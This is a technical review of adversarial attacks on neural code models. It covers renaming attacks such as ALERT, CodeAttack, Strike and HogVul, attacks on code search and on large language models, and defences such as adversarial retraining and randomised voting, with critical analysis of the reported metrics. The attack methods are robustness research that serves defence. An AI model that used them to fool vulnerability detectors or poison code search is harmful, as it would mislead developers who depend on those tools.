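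*XOXO* (2025), a paper on attacks against AI coding assistants, introduces Greedy Cayley Graph Search. It first tests each renaming separately, then combines them, starting from the one that leaves the model least confident. On the invented function, it would start from `input` and would have to drop `input` to find the working pair.

*HogVul* uses a particle swarm to search over sets of renamings. If one member of the swarm renames `copied` to `read_bytes` but `total_read` has worked better for another, the first becomes more likely to use `total_read`. When the swarm stops improving, the attack switches to changing the program's syntax, and it can switch back to renaming later.

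Across nine combinations of model and vulnerability dataset, HogVul's success rate was on average 26.37 points higher than ALERT's. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search, since HogVul can change loops and other structures as well as names. The paper also shows, in support of its swarm search, that the resulting programs end up closer together than those from greedy, genetic or MHM search. But programs can also end up close together when a search is stuck, so this is weak evidence that the swarm search finds better renamings.

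A search also has to work differently when the attacker sees only labels, because the attacker can't tell which unsuccessful change came closest. In *Shield broken*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate the model's confidence from similarities between programs, then use a greedy or genetic search to choose changes that preserve the program's behaviour. The genetic version succeeded in 49.0% of attacks against LineVul, a vulnerability detector. That was 2.5 times the rate of DIP, an earlier attack that inserts code with no effect.

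Attackers can also reduce the number of queries an existing search needs. *Cost-effective adversarial attacks against Code LLM with model attention* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses small proxy models to predict how each change would shift the victim model's attention, meaning the weight it gives to each part of the program. The paper's method, ADVSEL, discards unpromising changes before querying the victim. Added to three existing attacks, it cut queries by 35% to 43% and lowered success rates by less than 1%. If it cut ALERT's queries by as much, the full attack would need less than twice as many queries as the greedy stage alone does now, instead of nearly three times as many.

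## Does the attack work on models that write text or code?

A model that summarises a function, or translates it into another programming language, produces a sequence of tokens instead of a label. It does assign a probability to any given output,

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

but an attack that lowers the probability of the correct output may achieve nothing, because the model can word the same summary differently. Attackers therefore compare the output with a reference answer from the dataset and try to lower some measure of quality, $Q$.

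### What counts as success

For CodeAttack, Jha and Reddy require the quality to fall by at least a set amount $\phi$. If $F(x)$ is the model's output for program $x$, an attack succeeds when

$$Q(F(x)) - Q(F(x')) \ge \phi$$

Du and colleagues and Duan and colleagues instead require the new summary to score zero on BLEU-4. This version of BLEU compares sequences of one to four words:

$$\text{BLEU-4} = B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

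Here $p_n$ is the share of the summary's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and $B$ is a penalty for summaries that are too short.

A correct summary can get a BLEU score of zero. Suppose the reference is "returns the number of items in the list" and the model writes "returns how many items the list contains". The two share four words but no sequence of three or four, so $p_3$ and $p_4$ are zero, and so is the score. Some versions of BLEU add one to the counts for longer sequences, so their score is zero only if no word matches. Du and colleagues take a zero to mean that the summary doesn't match the reference at all. Duan and colleagues describe it as a loss of four-word overlap, which is much easier for an attack to cause.

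Both criteria also require the attacker to have the reference summary. Someone attacking a classifier can treat its first prediction as the correct label, but a model's first summary may already be poor. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this and present their attack, Strike, mainly as a way to test robustness. They leave out summaries that score zero before the attack, because these would otherwise count as successes.

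When Strike attacks a summarisation model, it uses BLEU in place of the probability it would get from a classifier. This works even if the model returns only text, but BLEU is a coarse measure. If a renaming leaves the summary unchanged, the attacker learns nothing from it, even if it brought the model close to producing different words. Ranking variables by BLEU has the same problem, since a variable gets a score of zero whenever hiding it leaves the summary unchanged.

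### How CodeAttack works

CodeAttack assumes black-box access with scores, like the attacks on classifiers. It edits individual tokens, as the text attacks do:

1. Mask each token in turn, and rank the tokens by how much this changes the logits of the output.
2. Take the highest-ranked token, mask all its sub-tokens, and use CodeBERT's masked language model to suggest 50 replacements.
3. Discard replacements that break the rules below.
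4. Submit the program with each remaining replacement. Stop if the quality has fallen by $\phi$ and the program is still similar enough to the original.
5. Otherwise keep one replacement and go on to the next token.

The text describes a greedy search for the most damaging replacement, but the pseudocode doesn't compare the replacements. Read literally, it keeps the last one tried.

CodeAttack sorts tokens into keywords, identifiers, arguments (such as numbers and strings) and operators, which include brackets and punctuation. If $C$ gives the classes of a token other than operators, and $Op$ gives the operators it contains, a replacement $s$ for token $v$ has to satisfy

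$$C(s) = C(v), \qquad |C(s)| = |C(v)|, \qquad \big|\,|Op(s)| - |Op(v)|\,\big| \le 1$$

A keyword can therefore become another keyword, and a name can become another name. The replacement can also have one more or one fewer operator than the original, which Jha and Reddy compare to a typing mistake.

The attack can change up to 40% of the tokens, but the cosine similarity between the original and modified programs must stay above 0.5. This similarity limit is loose, since successful attacks on classifiers typically leave a similarity of about 0.97, although the two figures may come from different embeddings.

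### Results on translation, repair and summarisation

Jha and Reddy attacked models that translate between C# and Java, repair short buggy Java functions, and summarise functions in PHP, Python and Java. They scored summaries with BLEU and code with CodeBLEU, which adds comparisons of syntax and data flow to BLEU. Both scores run from 0 to 100 here. The table gives success rates and average query counts for CodeAttack and two text attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack. RoBERTa is a model pretrained on ordinary text.

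| Task | Victim model | Quality before and after CodeAttack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C# to Java | CodeT5 | 73.99 → 61.72 | 28.29%, 95 | 75.83%, 164 | 89.3%, 37 |
| C# to Java | CodeBERT | 71.16 → 54.14 | 49.2%, 74 | 70.1%, 290 | 97.7%, 26 |
| C# to Java | GraphCodeBERT | 66.80 → 38.81 | 38.70%, 83 | 94.33%, 176 | 98%, 21 |
| Java repair | CodeT5 | 61.13 → 53.21 | 58.84%, 91 | 94.33%, 263 | 99.36%, 31 |
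| Java repair | CodeBERT | 61.33 → 52.02 | 81.61%, 46 | 95.31%, 183 | 99.39%, 26 |
| Java repair | GraphCodeBERT | 62.16 → 51.97 | 78.92%, 51 | 96.20%, 174 | 99.52%, 25 |
| PHP summaries | CodeT5 | 20.06 → 11.06 | 64.6%, 410 | 78.4%, 1,014 | 82.8%, 315 |
| PHP summaries | CodeBERT | 19.76 → 10.88 | 61.10%, 358 | 56.47%, 1,913 | 88.32%, 204 |
| PHP summaries | RoBERTa | 19.06 → 10.98 | 62.60%, 357 | 60.46%, 1,742 | 87.51%, 183 |

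CodeAttack had the highest success rate and the fewest queries in all nine cases, and it usually changed only one to three tokens. Its success rate was lower on summaries of Java functions, ranging from 50.14% with RoBERTa to 80.80% with CodeT5.

The success rates are a poor measure of how much damage the attack did, because Jha and Reddy don't give a value for $\phi$, the drop in score required for success. In repair with CodeT5, 99.36% of attacks succeeded but the average score fell by only 7.92 points, so $\phi$ can't have been much more than eight points. BERT-Attack succeeded less often on the same task but lowered the score slightly more, to 52.70.

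The query counts seem to leave out the queries used to rank variables, which number about 46 for a C# function of average length. With these included, the attack on CodeT5 would take about 83 queries, still about half of BERT-Attack's 164.

### What happens without the ranking

Jha and Reddy tested the parts of CodeAttack on C# to Java translation. One version edited tokens chosen at random, and another edited the highest-ranked tokens without the rules on replacements. The ranked version damaged the translations more and took fewer queries on all three models, but the two versions had similar success rates.

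This resembles the result for classifiers, where ranking the variables saved queries but hardly changed how often the attack succeeded. The larger drop in quality probably comes from the stopping rule. Both versions stop once the quality has fallen by $\phi$, and an edit to an influential token is more likely to lower it by much more than that.

If these query counts leave out the ranking too, the saving may not be real.

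Another version of the attack could change only operators. It succeeded less often and did less damage than a version that could also change keywords, names and arguments, but the programs it altered stayed closer to the originals.

### Why these edits are not renamings

CodeAttack can change one occurrence of a name without changing the others. In one C# example, it changes the type in `WriteByte(byte b)` to `bytes`, which isn't a built-in C# type. In another, the loop header `for (int j = 0; j < mbr.NumColumns; j++)` becomes `for (int j > 0; jj < mbr.NumColumns; j++)`, which doesn't compile.

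Three people checked the syntax of a sample of attacked programs, because the datasets contain fragments that can't be compiled. They judged 70% of the C# programs, 60% of the Java programs and 76.19% of the Python programs to be correct. These percentages suggest samples of about 20 programs per language, which are too small to compare the languages reliably. A program with correct syntax may also behave differently from the original.

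Jha and Reddy argue that small mistakes in code are a fair test of these models because the models treat code much as people read it. Human judges saw a mixed set of 50 original and attacked programs and judged 72.1% of them to be original. If half the programs were attacked and the judges recognised every original, they missed about 44% of the attacked ones.

But when the input program is broken, a worse translation isn't necessarily the model's mistake. A model that faithfully copies `jj` into its Java output will score lower against a reference that has `j`. So CodeAttack's success rates can't be compared with those of attacks that rename a variable consistently and leave the program's behaviour unchanged.

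Consistent renaming would not entirely solve the problem for translation. If an attack renames `b` to `value` everywhere, a correct translation should use `value` too, but the reference still has `b`, so the CodeBLEU score would fall even though the translation was correct. A fairer test would also rename the variable in the reference, or run the translated program and compare its behaviour with the original's.

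GraphCodeBERT had the largest drop in C# to Java translation. Jha and Reddy attribute this to its training on relationships between identifiers. Changing one occurrence of a variable can break those relationships, but renaming every occurrence the same way leaves them unchanged, so the result doesn't show that GraphCodeBERT is unusually sensitive to ordinary renaming.

### Summaries fall more often than labels

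In the 2023 comparison by Du and colleagues, summarisation models were easier to attack than classifiers. Averaged over five attacks and three models, the success rate was 52.25% for summarisation, 24.39% for clone detection and 22.62% for vulnerability detection. Attacks on summarisation also took fewer queries, averaging 366 per program, compared with 1,079 and 1,182 for the two classification tasks.

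The difference comes from the renaming attacks. Excluding StyleTransfer, which doesn't change names, the averages are about 61%, 30% and 24%. StyleTransfer did slightly worse on summarisation than on vulnerability detection. This makes sense if the models take much of a summary's wording from names, especially the method's own name.

Du and colleagues conclude that models are less robust when they generate text, but the models' scores before the attack differed greatly between tasks. The vulnerability detectors were right at least 97% of the time. The summarisation models scored only 15 to 19 on BLEU, so losing a few matching words may have been enough to reduce many summaries' scores to zero. Du and colleagues also describe skipping programs that a classifier already gets wrong, but they describe no equivalent rule for summaries that already score zero.

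The absolute success rates also depend on the setup. ALERT succeeded on 48.58% of summaries by CodeBERT in this comparison and on 62.50% in Duan and colleagues' experiments, even though both used Java functions from the same collection and CodeBERT models with a BLEU score of 18.75.

### An attack on code search

Programmers often look for code by describing what they want. A search system turns the description and every program in its collection into embeddings, then returns the programs whose embeddings are most similar to the description's. An attacker can try to make an irrelevant program rank high.

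Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, made code score as more similar to a search by renaming its functions and variables. For example, the Python function `write_fits` writes a table to a file. To match the search "fastest way to load data", the attack renames the function to `load_fast` and changes its variable names too. This raises its similarity to the search from 0.26 to 0.68 as measured by CodeT5+, a small open model, and from 0.02 to 0.47 as measured by Nomic-embed-code, a model about 60 times larger.

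The attack chooses names using only the small model, whose gradients the attacker can see. If sub-token $t$ of an identifier occurs at positions $P_t$, replacing it with $t'$ changes the similarity by roughly

$$(e_{t'} - e_t) \cdot \sum_{i \in P_t} g_i$$

where $e_t$ and $e_{t'}$ are the embeddings of the two sub-tokens and $g_i$ is the gradient at position $i$. The attack adds a bonus for sub-tokens that resemble words in the search, and requires new names to keep the original naming style, such as words joined by underscores. It doesn't rank the variables. The approximation treats the effects of different replacements as independent, so the attack can choose them all at once. It repeats this for five rounds and keeps the best version.

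Wang and colleagues also ran an adapted version of CodeAttack on Voyage-code-3, a closed commercial embedding model. This is a rare test of a ranked attack on a current closed model. It was possible because an embedding service returns vectors, from which the attacker can calculate a similarity and use it as a score. These are the results for 1,000 pairs of searches and Python programs:

| Attack on Voyage-code-3 | Average rise in similarity | Pairs with a rise | Calls to Voyage-code-3 |
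|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack, adapted | 0.05 | 907 | 10.8 million |
| Names chosen on CodeT5+ | 0.28 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

CodeAttack used about 10,800 calls per pair and had less than a fifth of the effect. The attacks also choose names differently, so the comparison doesn't show that ranking is a bad idea. CodeAttack uses a masked language model to generate names that fit the code, but names chosen to suit the search are likely to work better here.

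On the same dataset, Voyage-code-3 gives an irrelevant program an average similarity of 0.38 and the correct program 0.71, so a rise of 0.28 closes most of the gap. The attack was weaker on C++ programs, where the average rise on Voyage-code-3 was 0.14.

To measure the effect on search results, Wang and colleagues altered 10% of the irrelevant programs for each search. Voyage-code-3 ranked the correct program first in 79.4% of searches before the attack and 4.4% after it. But this test aimed about 50 altered programs at each search. In a more realistic version, 20 searches shared one collection of about 500 programs, with only one altered program aimed at each search. Nomic-embed-code ranked the correct program in the top five 95% of the time, the same as before the attack, though often no longer first.

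### Large language models

Many hosted language models return only text, and few published attacks on code models are designed to work without the model's scores. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (2024) cites more than ten black-box attacks that use those scores and only one, DIP, that uses just the final label, and DIP doesn't rename anything.

An attacker can avoid the problem by preparing the attack on a small model, as Wang and colleagues did. *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (2023) had already studied whether attacks computed on a small code model also work on five large language models.

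Wang and colleagues tested their renamed programs on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro as well. Each model received a description and a set of functions, and had to pick the function that matched. The attack altered two of the wrong functions, using names it had chosen on CodeT5+. The table gives the models' accuracy, averaged over five programming languages, for the full attack and for versions that leave out one part of it:

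| Names in the two altered functions | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Full attack | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| Without gradients | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| Without the bonus for words like those in the description | 88.4% | 86.6% |
| Without keeping the naming style | 90.4% | 91.4% |

Removing the naming style hardly changed similarity in the embedding models, but it eliminated most of the attack's effect on the language models. Wang and colleagues suggest that incoherent names are less convincing to these models. Random strings often misled small classifiers as effectively as real names did, but the tasks also differ, because here the names have to make a function look like the answer to a specific description. *NameTrap* likewise found that chosen names sway coding agents more than random ones.

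Duan and colleagues tested the Strike attack on two newer code models, StarCoderBase-1B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, but used the models only as vulnerability detectors. Strike, which doesn't rank identifiers, succeeded on 99.96% of functions with the Qwen model.

No published work appears to test ranked renaming on a large language model that writes summaries, translations or programs. The ranked attacks on generated output were tested on small models such as CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5. A ranked attack was also tested on Voyage-code-3, but that model produces embeddings.

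A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so if the summary changes when a variable's name is hidden, the change may be due to chance. Such a test could average several answers to reduce this effect, but that would multiply the number of queries. With ten variables, 30 names for each and five answers per version, ranking the variables would take 50 queries and a full greedy search another 1,500.

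Ranking the variables on a small model would save the work of ranking them on the target model. This would work only if the same variables matter to both models, which Wang and colleagues' results don't establish. They found that programs with the largest similarity increases on CodeT5+ also tended to have the largest increases on the larger embedding models, with rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.60 for Python, but they compared whole programs, not individual variables.

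## What does a high success rate say about a model, and does retraining lower it?

A renaming that changes a model's answer proves that the model fails on that program, but the model may still be vulnerable if a search finds no such renaming, because the search tests only a tiny fraction of possible renamings.

Let $N(x)$ be the set of all allowed renamings of program $x$. The share of programs that at least one of them would break is

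$$B = \frac{|\{x \in X : M(x') \neq M(x) \text{ for some } x' \in N(x)\}|}{|X|}$$

An attack can only count the programs for which it finds a renaming, so its success rate is a lower bound on $B$.

### How far below the true share a rate can be

An attack's success rate can be far below the true share of programs for which some renaming works, even when the candidate names stay the same. When Wen and colleagues paired MHM with beam search in vulnerability detection, the pair's success rate was about 20 points higher than that of either search alone, so each had missed many working renamings. The true share could be higher than the pair's rate.

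Ranking models by a single attack is therefore risky. Zhang and colleagues attacked three clone detectors. Under ALERT, GraphCodeBERT looks by far the most robust, with an attack success rate of 10.40% against 28.67% for CodeBERT and 29.20% for CodeT5. Under RNNS, the rates are 41.28% for GraphCodeBERT, 46.50% for CodeBERT and 39.61% for CodeT5, so GraphCodeBERT loses most of its advantage over CodeBERT and is slightly less robust than CodeT5. RNNS also draws on different names, so the two attacks give lower bounds for different sets of allowed renamings.

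The bound holds only if the renamed program behaves the same as the original. Duan and colleagues checked Strike's renamings for missed occurrences and name clashes. They found that 99.58% passed, 0.19% failed, and the rest were inconclusive. Invalid renamings are probably too rare to matter much in an attack that renames variables this reliably.

A success rate also describes the worst name an attacker can find, not a typical one. If one name out of 300 changes the model's label, the attack succeeds, even though a programmer choosing among those names at random would cause the mistake only once in 300 times. So a 50% success rate doesn't mean the model would lose half its correct answers on code from a team with different naming habits.

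### Some models start close to a mistake

The vulnerability detectors are right on only about 64% of Devign functions, which is not far above guessing. Suppose a two-class model knows the answer for some programs and flips a coin for the rest, with both classes equally common. If its accuracy is $a$, it guesses wrong on a share $1-a$ of all programs and guesses right on an equal share. The share of its correct answers that are lucky guesses is then

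$$\frac{1-a}{a}$$

This is 56% at 64% accuracy and 3% at 97%, the accuracy of the clone detectors. Real models don't divide programs so neatly, but the calculation shows why a small change may overturn many of a weak detector's correct answers. In the logged attack on a vulnerability detector, the model initially gave the correct label a probability of only 0.599.

This fits ALERT's results on CodeBERT, where Yang and colleagues found a success rate about twice as high in vulnerability detection as in clone detection. The difference may be partly because clone detection involves two programs, which could make it harder to attack. Duan and colleagues, for example, change only the first program of each pair. The results therefore don't show that vulnerability detectors rely on names twice as much.

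Mu and colleagues attacked a much more accurate vulnerability detector. Their CodeBERT was right on 98.90% of programs from the OWASP benchmark, a collection of Java test programs, and ALERT succeeded on only 1.67% of them. The OWASP programs differ from Devign's in more than difficulty, so the low rate can't be attributed to accuracy alone. It also doesn't show that the detector was robust, because MHM succeeded on 41.94%.

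High accuracy doesn't guarantee a low success rate either. Zhang and colleagues' CodeBERT classifiers for Java250 and Python800 classified 96.91% and 96.39% of programs correctly, about the same accuracy as their clone detector. RNNS made more than 75% of those correct answers wrong on each dataset, compared with less than half in clone detection. On the OWASP programs, PLBART was slightly more accurate than CodeBERT, at 99.62%, but ALERT succeeded about nine times as often against PLBART as against CodeBERT.

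Strike turned 99.23% of CodeBERT's correct "vulnerable" answers into "safe" and 98.50% of its correct "safe" answers into "vulnerable". These results count against the idea that a weak detector is easy to attack because it leans towards one answer and almost any change pushes it towards that answer. Strike also edits the program's structure, so these rates are not due to renaming alone.

A fairer comparison between two models would use programs that both models classify correctly with similar confidence. None of these studies reports success rates by the model's confidence before the attack, so it is unclear how much of the difference in success rates between tasks comes from that confidence.

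### Retraining on attacked programs

The usual defence is adversarial fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on attacked programs with their correct labels. Yang and colleagues ran ALERT on the training set, skipping programs that the model misclassified or that had no local variables. For each remaining program, they kept the first renamed version that fooled the model or, if none did, the version that most lowered the model's confidence in the correct label. They then fine-tuned the model on both the original and renamed programs.

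The retrained CodeBERT correctly classified 87.59% of the programs with which ALERT had fooled the original model on the test set, and the retrained GraphCodeBERT correctly classified 92.32%. Accuracy was lower on programs that MHM had produced with the same pool of names, at 67.89% for CodeBERT and 75.93% for GraphCodeBERT.

These gains look larger than they are because the test set contains only programs that the original model got wrong, which puts the starting accuracy at 0%. When Wen and colleagues gave ALERT's successful programs to other models that had not been retrained, only about 30% fooled them, so a model that had never seen an attacked program would classify about 70% correctly. A retrained model starts from the original model's weights, so it may share more of the original's mistakes than an unrelated model does. Still, the experiment lacks the control it needs, a model given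 the same extra training without the attacked programs.

More importantly, the test does not rerun the search against the retrained model. Suppose that, after retraining, a detector gives `buffer_empty` the same label when `buffer` is renamed `queue`. An attacker can still try `stack`, `pool` or any other name and see how the detector responds to each.

### Attacking the retrained models again

Zhang and colleagues ran RNNS and MHM against the CodeBERT models that Yang and colleagues had retrained. The table puts the results next to those for ordinary CodeBERT models and next to the original test on old programs:

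| Task | Old ALERT programs classified correctly after retraining | RNNS success, ordinary → retrained model | MHM success, ordinary → retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 88.11% | 69.18% → 95.37% | 50.51% → 92.23% |
| Clone detection | 87.31% | 46.50% → 12.90% | 39.66% → 28.17% |
| Authorship attribution | 87.36% | 73.39% → 51.88% | 64.70% → 43.26% |

In the new attacks, the retrained clone detector was much harder to fool with RNNS, but the retrained vulnerability detector failed on almost every function. It also failed sooner, with RNNS needing 282 queries on average instead of 588. On the old programs, by contrast, retraining had seemed to work about equally well on all three tasks.

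Zhang and colleagues do not make this comparison between ordinary and retrained models. It is weaker for authorship attribution, because the two papers' original models had different accuracies (90.35% and 82.57%). In vulnerability detection, the original accuracies were identical.

Retraining on ALERT's programs seems to have made the vulnerability detector more vulnerable to other attacks, though nobody has shown why. Under attack by RNNS, the ordinary detector still gets about 20% of all test programs right, while the retrained one would get less than 5% right even if retraining had raised its accuracy to 100%. The retrained detector may have been more accurate, giving the attack more borderline answers to overturn, but that can't fully explain the attack's higher success rate.

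Zhang and colleagues also retrained CodeBERT on programs from RNNS. They used contrastive training, which in general teaches a network to represent two versions of the same program similarly. These are the success rates before and after:

| Task | RNNS | MHM | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 69.18% → 40.46% | 50.51% → 23.69% | 52.29% → 24.53% |
| Authorship attribution | 73.39% → 19.81% | 64.70% → 23.58% | 34.98% → 14.28% |
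| Java250 | 75.12% → 19.67% | 74.03% → 6.65% | 50.50% → 42.91% |

This worked much better, and accuracy on unmodified programs rose slightly on Java250 and in vulnerability detection. However, the Java250 results show the danger of testing a defence only with the attack that supplied its training data. RNNS's success rate fell by 55 points but ALERT's fell by less than eight, so ALERT went from the weakest of the three attacks on that task to the strongest. The highest rate in each row is the best available lower bound on the share of correct answers open to attack. After retraining, that share was still at least 40% in vulnerability detection and on Java250.

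The two retraining experiments differ in both the training method and the source of the attacked programs, so we can't tell whether their results differ because of the contrastive method or because of RNNS's larger variety of names.

### A broader test with new searches

Wen and colleagues tested retraining on three models and four tasks. For each attack, they split the programs they had attacked into two halves. They retrained the model on successful attacks from one half, mixed with original programs, and kept the other half for evaluation. They also ran the attacks again on the retrained models, so results on the old programs can be compared with results from new searches.

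For greedy search with masked-model names, the average success rates were:

| Task | Before retraining | New search after retraining | Change with new search | Change on old programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 52.07% | 47.42% | −4.65 points | −27.76 points |
| Clone detection | 15.16% | 8.44% | −6.72 points | −8.69 points |
| Problem classification | 52.15% | 37.80% | −14.35 points | −45.54 points |
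| Vulnerability detection | 61.19% | 62.43% | +1.24 points | −12.33 points |

Retraining seems to help on every task when the model is tested on old programs. Against a new search, most of the improvement disappears in authorship attribution and problem classification, and vulnerability detection gets slightly worse. Beam search's success rate on vulnerability detection also rises, from 62.21% to 65.22%.

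Retraining lowered the success rate of new searches by roughly eight or nine percentage points. Averaged over seven attacks, leaving out random search, success fell from about 45.4% to 37.09% with masked-model names and from about 49.9% to 40.84% with code-similarity names. The 37.09% matches the average the paper gives across attacks after retraining. The paper's headline improvement of 26.94% is the average fall in percentage points on old programs for attacks with code-similarity names, about three times the fall against new searches.

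The small increases in the attack's success rate on vulnerability detection don't necessarily mean that retraining did harm. Wen and colleagues report that retraining raised accuracy on this task by about 16 points. Any newly correct answers are then attacked as well, and they may be easy to overturn. With greedy search, the share of programs that the models got right under attack would have risen from about 24% to 30%, even though the success rate went up.

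But a gain of 16 points is surprisingly large. Contrastive retraining raised the score of Zhang and colleagues' vulnerability detector by only 1.4 points, to 65.14%. Wen and colleagues retrained on half of the original test data. If some of those programs closely resemble ones in the other half, the gain may not carry over to unfamiliar code.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Testing on stored programs is still common. Duan and colleagues retrained models on attacks against half of the test set, then used successful attacks on the other half as fixed evaluation sets. They say this doesn't measure robustness over the full test distribution. Models retrained on Strike's programs correctly classified an average of 68.62% of its stored vulnerability examples, compared with 50.84% for models retrained on ALERT's programs, which is about the accuracy of random guessing.

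Mu and colleagues tried to undo the attack instead, using EP-Shield, a seven-billion-parameter language model that finds unnatural names and replaces them before the classifier reads the program. With EP-Shield, CodeBERT recovered the correct answer on 98.81% of attacked clone pairs, compared with 89.32% after ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. The gap was much wider for CodeGPT, where fine-tuning recovered only 20.82%. On vulnerability examples from RNNS, an attack that contributed no training data, CodeBERT recovered 99.50% with EP-Shield and 73.02% with fine-tuning.

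These tests also use attacks that were finished before EP-Shield was applied. An attacker who queried EP-Shield and the classifier together could search for names that survive the cleaning, especially natural ones. With a threshold that catches most attacks, EP-Shield's detector also flags between 4% and 9% of unmodified programs as suspicious.

*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes ENBECOME, a defence that needs no retraining. It makes 100 copies of each input, randomly inserts, replaces or deletes characters in 90% of their identifiers, and takes a majority vote over the classifier's answers. An attack depends on particular names, so random edits may break it while leaving most correct answers intact.

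In vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, voting lowered ALERT's success rate from 46.80% to 8.74% and MHM's from 36.12% to 8.80%. Accuracy rose from 61.86% to 62.15%, although the abstract calls this a drop. Han and colleagues define the success rate as the share of a set of adversarial programs that the model misclassifies, which doesn't require a new search against the voting model. Such a search would be harder because a probability estimated from 100 votes has a standard error of up to 0.05, enough to hide the difference between two similar names. An attacker could repeat each query to reduce this error. Voting is also slower, taking 0.72 seconds per program compared with less than 0.02 for a retrained model.

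ENBECOME also aims to provide what a failed search can't, a guarantee that no renaming of up to $r$ identifiers will change the answer. The proof assumes that each copy hides all but $k$ of the program's $h$ identifiers. If an attacker changes $r$ of them, the chance that a copy still shows at least one changed name is

$$\beta = 1 - \frac{\binom{h-r}{k}}{\binom{h}{k}}$$

The other copies look the same before and after the attack, so the classifier gives the same answers on them. If $p_{\text{low}}$ and $p_{\text{high}}$ are cautious lower and upper estimates of the correct label's share of the vote, that label keeps its majority whenever

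$$p_{\text{low}} - \beta\, p_{\text{high}} > 0.5$$

If a program has ten identifiers and each copy shows one of them, then $\beta = r/10$. If all 100 votes are correct, $p_{\text{low}}$ is about 0.93 and $p_{\text{high}}$ is almost 1. The condition then holds for up to four changed names but not for five, so even a unanimous vote can't protect the program against an attacker who renames half its identifiers.

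On average, the guarantee covers 1.63 of 6.55 identifiers in vulnerability detection and 2.39 of 8.20 in clone detection. For comparison, successful attacks on Zhang and colleagues' CodeBERT vulnerability detector renamed about three variables on average.

The proof's guarantee also doesn't extend to ENBECOME, because the proof assumes that hidden names disappear completely, and ENBECOME only edits their characters. If an attack renames `buffer` to `queue`, a copy might contain `bufQfer` before the attack and `quQeue` after it. The classifier can still tell these apart, so its answers may differ. The guarantee would hold for a version that replaced each selected name with the same mask token.
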